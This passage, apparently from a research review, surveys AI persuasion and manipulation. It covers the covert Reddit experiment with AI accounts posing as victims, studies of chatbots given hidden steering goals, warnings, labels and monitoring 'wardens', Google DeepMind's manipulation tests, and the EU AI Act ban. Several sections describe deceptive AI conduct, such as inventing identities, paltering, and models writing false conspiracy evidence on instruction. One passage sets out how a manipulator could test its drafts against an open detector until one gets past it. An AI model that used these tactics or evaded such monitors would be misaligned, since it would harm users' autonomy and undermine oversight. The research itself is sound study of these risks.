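Reddit's spam filters did better than its users at catching the accounts. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that the filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their comments from other people. But the filters did not expose the experiment. Reddit said it had not known what was happening, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The filters may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to what they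 wrote.

The moderators found out because the researchers emailed them. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes the email, in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules and defended the study as too important to forgo. The moderators told the forum's members on 26 April 2025, more than five months after the first comments. Nobody knows how long users would have needed to notice on their own, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on that time.

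Few people outside the university defended the study. The posters had not consented, and some had discussed personal matters with an AI posing as a victim or counsellor. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The researchers replied that an ethics committee had approved the project and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The moderators disputed that the study was necessary or new, since OpenAI had studied the forum without experimenting on anyone. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but warned the principal investigator. According to a university statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented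 on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the researchers themselves decided not to publish the results. Other scientists can therefore examine only the short summary.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took the other side

The Reddit posters knew that the replies were meant to persuade them, but not who was writing them. Participants in the second experiment knew they were using a chatbot, but not that it was meant to change their minds.

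*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation with an openly persuasive one.

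Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The meaning of the smaller number depends on how often people raised the topic, which the trial's abstract does not report. If 9% of users had raised it once, and each of those conversations had worked as well as an open one, the average across the whole group would be about 0.034. If everyone had discussed the policy every week, the same average would mean that the hidden arguments barely worked. This difference matters a great deal to a user who mentions the topic, but hardly matters to someone planning to sway a population this way, who cannot reach users who never mention it in either case.

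The abstract also doesn't report whether anyone noticed the steering. A small effect could mean that users noticed it, but it could equally mean that they never encountered it.

The hidden arguments may have been weak because a chatbot that has to hide its argument in an answer about something else has little room for evidence. Secrecy itself was probably not the cause. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, an AI was about as effective when participants knew that it would try to persuade them as when they did not. Halving the length of its answers made no detectable difference either. Its influence dropped sharply only when the researchers told it to argue without evidence.

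A chatbot that hides its attempt to persuade may also have to argue too gently to change people's minds. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a chatbot explicitly instructed to argue one side moved people 3.5 percentage points towards it, while similar conversations without those instructions had no detectable effect. The chatbot in the eight-week trial also always took the side the user had already rejected. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an earlier experiment with hidden persuasion about defence spending, found that people with moderate views were more likely to shift, while those with strong views tended to resist, and some became more convinced of their original position.

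The estimate of 0.034 is also uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. By the sample-size rule given earlier, groups that small can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.12 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make smaller differences detectable, but the true effect could still plausibly be zero or twice the estimate.

The comparison may overstate the open conversation's effect over a longer period. If that effect faded as the AI's did in the contest with expert persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05 within ten months. The hidden effect would presumably fade too once people stopped using the chatbot, but daily use could keep renewing it.

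### How quickly a hidden persuader could learn

Neither experiment tested a system that learns from its own results. The trial's chatbot had one fixed task, and nothing in the published design suggests that it tried different approaches and kept those that moved opinions most. The trial tested hidden persuasion, so it doesn't show what a fast search could achieve.

The Reddit software did search, but it tested its drafts on a language model standing in for the audience instead of on people. It wrote almost 17,000 drafts, and the model picked the 1,061 that were posted. The team does not describe updating the model as users awarded deltas.

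The team would have learned slowly from live results. To test whether a new style of argument raised the share of deltas by a fifth, from 17% to 20.4%, it would have needed about 1,950 posts for each style, by the same sample-size rule. At its actual pace of roughly nine posts a day, that comparison would have taken more than 14 months, even without any deletions.

Testing is harder with the chatbot, because reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations takes about 14,000 people per group. Telling whether a new version is a fifth more effective takes about 346,000 people per version, and if each test lasts eight weeks, there is time for only six a year. Clicks can be recorded within seconds and without effort, but a change of opinion on economic policy can be measured only by asking users, and too many questions about one policy could make them suspicious.

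Only a company with a very large audience could run such tests, and even then the search would take months. The company could speed it up by optimising for something visible in the chat, such as whether users say they agree, but it would risk selecting for polite agreement. This limits the general worry about machine speed, because search is fast only where feedback is fast. Feedback is fast for headlines and subscription screens, but so far not for political beliefs.

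### The case that experiments overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Kalla, one of those colleagues, has also found stronger effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

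The sceptics' argument starts from an old distinction in political science, which Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply to chatbots. A message has to pass two steps. People must receive it, and then they must accept it. Roughly,

effect on the population = share who receive the message × effect on those who do

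Most experiments measure only the second factor, because they pay people to supply the first.

The share of people who engage with a chatbot can be tiny. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 American midterm elections. Only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. If each of them had moved by 21 percentage points, as in the trial's open conversation, the average shift across everyone the campaign texted would be 0.36 points. That is less than the one point that the hidden chatbot achieved without asking for anyone's attention. The low reply rate may also be weak evidence about persuasion in particular, since many campaigns used these texts mainly to hear from voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

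Campaigns also have to pay to reach people. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues put the cost of persuading one voter with a chatbot at $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A saving of 25% to 52% is useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages.

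Tadepalli also cites the results of political campaigns and influence operations that used AI. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and Republicans lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points, the opposite of the expected error if AI advertising had won over voters late in the campaign. Of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, none got above the second level of a six-level scale of public reach. Several operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

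The election result is the weakest part of this case. The effect of advertisements made with AI doesn't show how persuasive AI is in conversation. Many other things also move an election by several points, and a one-point effect would be undetectable within a four-point polling error. The influence operations are better evidence because the people behind them were free to lie and had strong reasons to try hard. The operations failed at the first step, finding an audience, which is consistent with Tadepalli's view that laboratory studies test persuasion in "easy mode".

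People may find an AI's advice convincing without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants in a lottery for £97 decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 rated its advice as convincing, but their decisions did not detectably differ from those of people who got no advice. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI did increase giving, but the whole bonus at stake was £1. The two results need not conflict, because the AI in the donation experiment acted as a fundraiser while ChatGPT acted as an adviser. The lottery study also had only about 150 people per group, so it could reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

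### What the sceptics' evidence leaves out

One percentage point is small for a single user but may not be for a population. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and one percent of them is five million people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites a study in which campaign advertisements had a similar effect, changing people's vote choice by 0.7 points on average, though chance could explain that figure. A company that wanted to push everyone in the same direction would gain less than the full point, because the trial's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. If half the users already agreed with the company, only the other half could move towards it.

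Political opinions are also hard to change. People have often held them for years, and few ask a chatbot about economic policy. Many do ask what to buy. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes chatbots that insert undisclosed advertisements into their replies, and many participants said that the AI had influenced their decisions. The user has already raised the topic and wants a recommendation, so the chatbot doesn't have to find an audience or overturn a settled view. It also gets quick feedback if the user buys through a link. In these ways, shopping is much more like the headline and subscription tests than the eight-week trial.

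Scarce attention may be less of an obstacle once a conversation has begun. Participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had to complete only two turns but averaged seven. AI conversations can also change what people do, as well as what they say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. These participants had still agreed to take part, so the sceptics' point about getting people to start a conversation stands.

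The lack of visible AI persuasion is only weak evidence against successful hidden campaigns. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch. The Reddit experiment ran for months on a forum full of attentive readers, and the public learned of it because the people responsible wrote to the moderators, which a less scrupulous group would not have done. This doesn't show that successful hidden campaigns exist.

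Linch reads the same evidence more as the sceptics do, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense. But Linch argues that the Reddit experiment was more realistic because it was unethical. A real manipulator can let a model invent a trauma to win an argument, which researchers who follow the rules cannot do. Experiments could therefore overstate how easily AI finds an audience while understating how well it can persuade that audience.

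Some sceptics think the larger political risk is who controls the models. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) expects that people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes of opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale. But it warns that states with control over AI development could build their preferred narratives into the technology. A chatbot built this way would work much like the one in the eight-week trial, though it could steer its users on hundreds of topics for years. No trial has lasted long enough to measure the effect of that.

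## Whether warnings, disclosure and software help people notice

Hidden persuasion depends on people not realising what is happening, so the obvious remedy is to tell them. Researchers have tried labels, warnings, disclosures and software that monitors the conversation. The more people notice on their own, the less they need such help.

### What people notice unaided

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions with advice from a chatbot. Each person considered three scenarios, about either purchases or emotional problems such as conflicts. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that did not exist or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation. Some talked to a neutral chatbot, some to one with a secret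 goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and some to one with the same kind of goal plus a set of psychological tactics.

| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful option (purchases) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | Mentioned a hidden motive (purchases) | Mentioned a hidden motive (emotional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28% or 36% | 13% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Secret goal | 61% or 62% | 42% | 13% | 8% |
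| Secret goal and tactics | 60% | 42% | 29% | 10% |

(The abstract and the results section give different figures for two of the purchase rates.)

Between 76% and 87% of the people with a manipulative chatbot called it helpful. The researchers did not ask about hidden motives, so the last two columns count only people who raised the subject themselves, and others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. The tactics did not change more decisions, but they may have made the chatbot's hidden motives easier to notice. However, the difference over purchases seems to be only 11 people against 5, which could be chance.

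More people report noticing manipulation when asked about it directly. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had a shopping assistant steer people towards one of two products, then asked whether it had tried to influence them. About 61% said yes, though the question was a leading one. The steering still worked on these people, but less well than on the others.

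### Labels that name the source

The simplest remedy is a label stating that an AI wrote the message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Everyone read an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

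The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of about two points either way. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 92% of people accepted the labels, but they didn't hold AI authorship against the arguments. The word "expert" may have helped, and older people responded somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

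A label adds even less in a live conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. The bot shifted people's views by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label modelled on what European law now requires. At least 98% of both groups knew they were talking to an AI, and almost 30% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

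### Naming the intent

A third group in the same experiment saw the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of using facts and evidence, and the order to hide its goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone and had no information about what people had seen. Opinions in this group moved by 6.3 points, half as much as without any disclosure. People argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not detectably angrier. They also stayed slightly longer, so they did not resist by leaving early.

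Persuasion knowledge, the ability to recognise tactics, may explain the difference. "This AI has orders to persuade you and hide it" gives readers a reason to ask what is missing, whereas "An AI wrote this" doesn't identify a tactic, because an AI can also give balanced advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the position, the method and the concealment together, so it is unclear which mattered. If disclosing the concealment mattered, the same disclosure would help less against a persuader that has no orders to hide what it is doing.

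A general warning may help people resist AI persuasion even if they do not know the particular chatbot's intent. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They tested a short warning that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the answers may emphasise one side. Warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), or about two points out of 100. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would argue for gave them no detectable extra protection.

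Naming the intent doesn't always work. It made little difference in *Just the Facts*, the study of conspiracy theories described earlier. Evidence may matter more, and motives less, when people disagree about what happened than when they disagree about which policy to prefer.

Disclosure also did little in a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With a search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When people were warned about the promotion in advance and each promoted book was labelled "Sponsored", the share was 55.5%. That drop could be due to chance, although the published standard errors are also consistent with a true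 reduction of 12 points.

The labels may have done so little because they did not draw attention to how the chatbots treated the other books. The chatbots worked partly by making those books sound worse, adding caveats or describing them flatly. A shopper also has to pick something, whereas someone who distrusts a political argument, such as one about housing policy, can keep her old opinion. The sponsored book may also be perfectly good. When the researchers revealed which books the chatbot had promoted, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about five percentage points.

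### Flags during the conversation

People warned at the start still have to work out which replies are manipulative. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that points out such replies. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about, such as managing money, while the chatbot secretly pushed a harmful idea. Half of them saw a notice after the third reply, and from then on a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag highlighted the wording, named the tactic and explained the chatbot's possible goal.

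Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the harmful idea without the flags and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. Yet people with the flags carried on without any resistance in 40% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Much of the protection may therefore have come from people discounting the advice without saying so.

This is close to a best case, because the flags displayed the tactic that the chatbot had to choose before writing each reply. No real manipulator would supply this information. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier hardly agreed with two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

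Two other teams tested detectors that saw only the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) put a cartoon dog beside a chatbot that helped 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot used a dark pattern, such as flattery or a glowing description of the worse of two hotels. For one group, the dog barked and showed a warning that people could dismiss whenever the detector found something suspicious. That group followed the steered suggestions 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people who had no help, and 13% of them chose the worse hotel, compared with 50%.

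People resisted manipulation more with the barking dog, but they didn't appear to notice it more. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one, and the dog did not change this. People who had the dog may have seen no need to report what it had already found, but they also didn't rate the amount of manipulation any higher afterwards.

Other groups either read a briefing on the tactics beforehand or had to write a reply to each warning. They followed between 59% and 63% of the steered suggestions, which was not reliably different from the rate among people who had no help. But with only 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more, by the sample-size rule given earlier, so a briefing might work nearly as well as the dog.

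In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second language model, called a warden, as a private adviser to the user. The warden reads the conversation and, after each reply, either sends the user a note or sends nothing. It cannot block anything. The 120 participants chose a job candidate, an investment, a business strategy and how much access to give a coding assistant. Chatbots with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one.

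### More discerning or only more distrustful

Any of these remedies could reduce manipulation simply by making people believe less of everything. To check for this, researchers have to give the same remedy to people whose adviser is honest.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, show that such distrust can make an LLM less persuasive even when it argues for the expert view. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and to stay truthful. Some people first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In the strongest version of the warning, they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

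The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw it wrote more and resisted a truthful adviser by arguing more, which can look like critical thinking. Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right, and the warning's effect did not reliably differ between the two groups. A warning is itself persuasive, and a manipulator could use one to discredit an honest source.

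| Remedy | Effect on influence | Effect on honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | None detected | Not tested separately |
| Party-bias warning | Down 28% | The advice was truthful, so the 28% is a loss |
| General literacy warning | Down 48% | Not tested |
| Disclosure of intent and instructions | Down about half | Not tested |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels | From 61.2% to 55.5%, possibly chance | Not tested |
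| Flags from the chatbot's own plan | Down 78% | Not tested |
| Barking dog | From 71.7% to 53.7% | Not tested |
| Warden | From 65.4% to 30.4% | Down 8.6 percentage points |

The experiments measured influence in different ways, so their percentages can't be used to rank the remedies. In most of the experiments, the chatbot always had an agenda, so any increase in distrust counted as success.

Orchinik and Rand found that their warning lowered general trust in AI by less than one point out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging, but people whose general trust in AI is unchanged can still reject a true argument in a particular conversation. They leave the warning's effect on beneficial persuasion to future work.

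The warden study is the exception because half of each participant's conversations were with an honest assistant. With the warden, people followed the honest assistants' good advice 8.6 percentage points less often, but the drop for manipulative chatbots was about four times as large, so people became more discerning as well as more distrustful. The harm to honest conversations varied by task. The warden sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. When it flagged a legitimate request for access to files, people usually offered something narrower, such as a single file, which is arguably better than granting the full request.

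Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If p is the share of conversations that are manipulative, and a bad decision costs as much as a missed good one, the warden helps on balance when

35.0 × p > 8.6 × (1 − p)

This holds when p is above about 20%. If giving in to a manipulator is ten times as harmful as ignoring good advice, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A warden could therefore make sense for large investments or passwords at a much lower p than for dinner recipes.

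### Matching machine speed with machine detection

A person may need months to recognise a manipulative tactic, but detection software can check every reply within seconds, before the user acts on it. It has to do this without raising too many false alarms.

In the barking-dog group, the detector caught about 87% of the ten planned manipulations and barked at about 23% of the 18 ordinary replies. A few of those barks at ordinary replies may have been justified, but human readers found manipulation in only 2% of ordinary replies. Nearly a third of all barks were false, even though the researchers had made more than a third of the replies manipulative. If only one reply in a hundred were manipulative, only about one bark in 27 would be correct. People would probably learn to ignore the dog, as they do with computer security warnings.

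Someone also has to run the detector. The chatbot's company could do this most easily, but it may profit from the influence. An outside company would have to read people's private conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a model that anyone can download so that a later version might run on the user's own device, though theirs ran on a server. Small models may be good enough for the job. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a detector, or "warden", 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. But the targets were language models, and no single model predicted people's decisions well.

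Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. Wachowiak and colleagues raise the possibility that a warden could itself steer people if it were more suspicious of some political views or companies than others. They also do not know whether people responded to the content of the advice or just to having a warden there.

None of these studies included a persuader trained to evade the detector, which is the most important test for a contest between machines. A manipulator can download an open detector as easily as a user can, and check its drafts before sending them. Suppose the detector catches 87% of manipulative replies and its mistakes are independent. If a system writes 12 drafts, as in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, there is about an 80% chance that at least one passes. In practice the drafts would resemble each other, which would lower the chance, but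 the system could also learn which wording gets through.

The book experiment suggests that hiding manipulation makes it less effective. In another version, Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its promotion. People's score for identifying promoted books, which counts anyone who noticed nothing as zero, fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. But the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%. Since 20% would have chosen one by chance, hiding the promotion cut the chatbot's influence by about half. A detector that forced manipulators to be this subtle would be useful even if it rarely caught them. However, this chatbot was following a simple instruction, and manipulators that searched for better tactics might find some that are both subtle and strong.

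### How long protection lasts

All these studies measured protection within a single session, so they cannot show whether it lasts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the effect of their disclosure could weaken as people get used to it, and Smith and colleagues raise the same concern about flags. Smith and colleagues also worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulator they should leave. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show whether flags would have made people leave sooner.

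There is slightly more evidence on whether people stay protected when the tactic changes. In the first of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others. The second used a different company's model and 15 other political topics. The warning's effect did not vary detectably across these tactics, models or topics, perhaps because the warning described a motive rather than particular tactics. The barking-dog study briefed people on exactly the five tactics they then met, so it could not show whether the briefing would help against a tactic it didn't cover.

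Even the literacy experiments compared different persuaders and did not test one that adapts. Their chatbots could not use one warned person's responses to adjust their approach to the next. A company that tested replies on users who had all seen the warning would keep the replies that still persuaded them.

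## How developers and regulators test for manipulation

Labels, warnings and detectors protect people who are already using a chatbot. Developers can test for manipulation before release by having the model try to influence volunteers, and regulators can require such tests or ban the manipulative practices they reveal. Both have to decide what counts as a failure, and they usually examine one version of a system that will soon change.

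### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind ran an unusually broad test on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies with a total of 10,101 people, with one study for each combination of country (the United Kingdom, the United States or India) and subject (public policy, finance or health).

Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to indicate whether they supported a policy, how they would divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About two thirds then discussed the question with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The researchers always gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the risky fund. In half of these conversations, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other half, they specified no tactics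 and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

The control group read cards instead of chatting, and the cards also favoured one side. Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, and the researchers revealed this at the end.

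The study separates two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person when someone tries to bypass their reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is against the person's interests. The researchers estimated process harm by counting manipulative tactics in Gemini's replies, and outcome harm by recording changes in beliefs and behaviour. The second measure is rough because it also counts harmless changes, such as switching funds after hearing a good argument.

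| Result | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| People held their original view more strongly | Both versions of Gemini beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the version told to manipulate did best | The version with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards |
| People reversed their view | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | The version told to manipulate beat the other version and the cards |
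| People agreed to a step such as signing a petition | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| People gave up money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The researchers suggest that talking about the funds may have helped people understand them, which would be ordinary persuasion. Gemini's safety training may have made it dull in health, where participants found it more repetitive. The health cards, which quoted invented customer reviews, were also unusually persuasive.

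The comparison with cards shows how much a conversation adds to reading, but a further group talking to an even-handed chatbot would have helped to separate the effect of manipulation from that of conversation itself. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to how people in another would respond.

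### Why counting tactics is not enough

An AI judge searched Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and disparagement of other groups. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a hidden goal. A monitor that counted tactics would therefore rate the first version more than three times as manipulative, even though the two versions did not differ detectably in how often they changed people's views on policy.

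They may still have differed somewhat. If the groups were equal in size, each version talked to about 1,120 people per subject. By the sample-size rule given earlier, that is enough to reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points when roughly half the people respond, but not a much smaller one.

People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group or made them doubt their surroundings. This doesn't prove that appeals to fear make people harder to persuade, because Gemini may have used them when a conversation was already going badly.

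A monitor that only counts tactics could therefore flag a clumsy chatbot and miss an effective one. Detectors like the barking dog have this problem because they look for known tactics. Their counts are still a useful and inexpensive measure of process harm, but a developer has to study people to learn about outcomes. Simulated users are a poor substitute even for counting tactics, since Gemini used more manipulative tactics with them than with real participants.

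### What a single test misses

Google DeepMind tested one model with fixed instructions, but a deployed chatbot can become more persuasive without any change to the model. Its company can rewrite the instructions, give it a memory of past conversations or add a program that chooses among several draft replies. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing among drafts in this way made open models almost a third more persuasive.

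Companies also replace the models. OpenAI released the flattering HH version of ChatGPT about a month after its predecessor. Repeating nine studies for every update would be slow and expensive, but a smaller test may miss gradual change. Suppose each monthly update makes one more person in a hundred change their mind. A test with 1,120 people per version would probably pass every update, because it can reliably detect only differences of at least six points. After a year, the total change would be 12 points. The developer could catch this by comparing each update with the version from the start of the year instead of the previous one.

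A system that learns from its users might also treat some of them differently from others. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to give harmful advice only to the 2% of users who rewarded it. A test group of 1,120 volunteers would include about 22 such people. Even if the chatbot changed the minds of all 22, the result for the whole group would move by only about two percentage points. The test would also have to run after the system had learned whom to target, which could be long after its release.

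### Telling a model to be accurate

A developer who finds that a model can mislead people might tell it to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, as part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-checker rated about 91% of the theories false.

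The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Version | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

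OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, but instructing the model to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds. The instruction did not detectably weaken the arguments against them.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but its arguments had only 64% of their former effect. By these figures, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the reduction and failures to argue for the theory account for the remainder, although Costello and colleagues emphasize the failures more.

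This seems to conflict with the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The difference may be due to the topics. Someone arguing about housing policy can find true evidence for either side, so lies add little, but there is much less true evidence for a claim that the Earth is flat. If so, an accuracy rule would protect people better against false factual claims than against one-sided advice about politics or shopping.

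Even the accurate version raised belief in conspiracy theories by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. Paltering is hard to detect because a fact-checker who examines the claims one by one will find nothing wrong.

An instruction also protects people only if the person writing the instructions wants it there. The fourth experiment therefore tested whether newer models would resist an instruction that allowed them to invent evidence for a conspiracy theory:

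| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead. A developer can evidently build this resistance into a capable model, but three of the four companies had not done so. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the AI's false claims also helped, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But outside an experiment, people would first have to know that the AI had misled them.

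### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some kinds of manipulation outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the main ban, in Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
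2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

According to the European Commission, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. A system may learn such techniques from its training data, or because training on people's feedback rewards them. The ban would also cover an automated search that found a manipulative technique its owners never asked for. However, a provider that took suitable precautions is not at fault if the manipulation is incidental.

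The ban can also protect people who notice the influence but cannot resist it. The guidelines' examples of deception include a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, behaves well, and then goes back to its old behaviour.

Material distortion means more than a minor influence. Authorities normally assess how the system would affect an average member of the group it targets. A chatbot that misleads only the most gullible 2% could pass that test, but under the guidelines, authorities can also consider the effect on particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

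Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the penalties are so severe. Under *Recital 29*, one of the Act's explanatory passages, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists companion chatbots designed to be more engaging among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they don't manipulate or deceive. The clinging farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found would not meet that condition, but a regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

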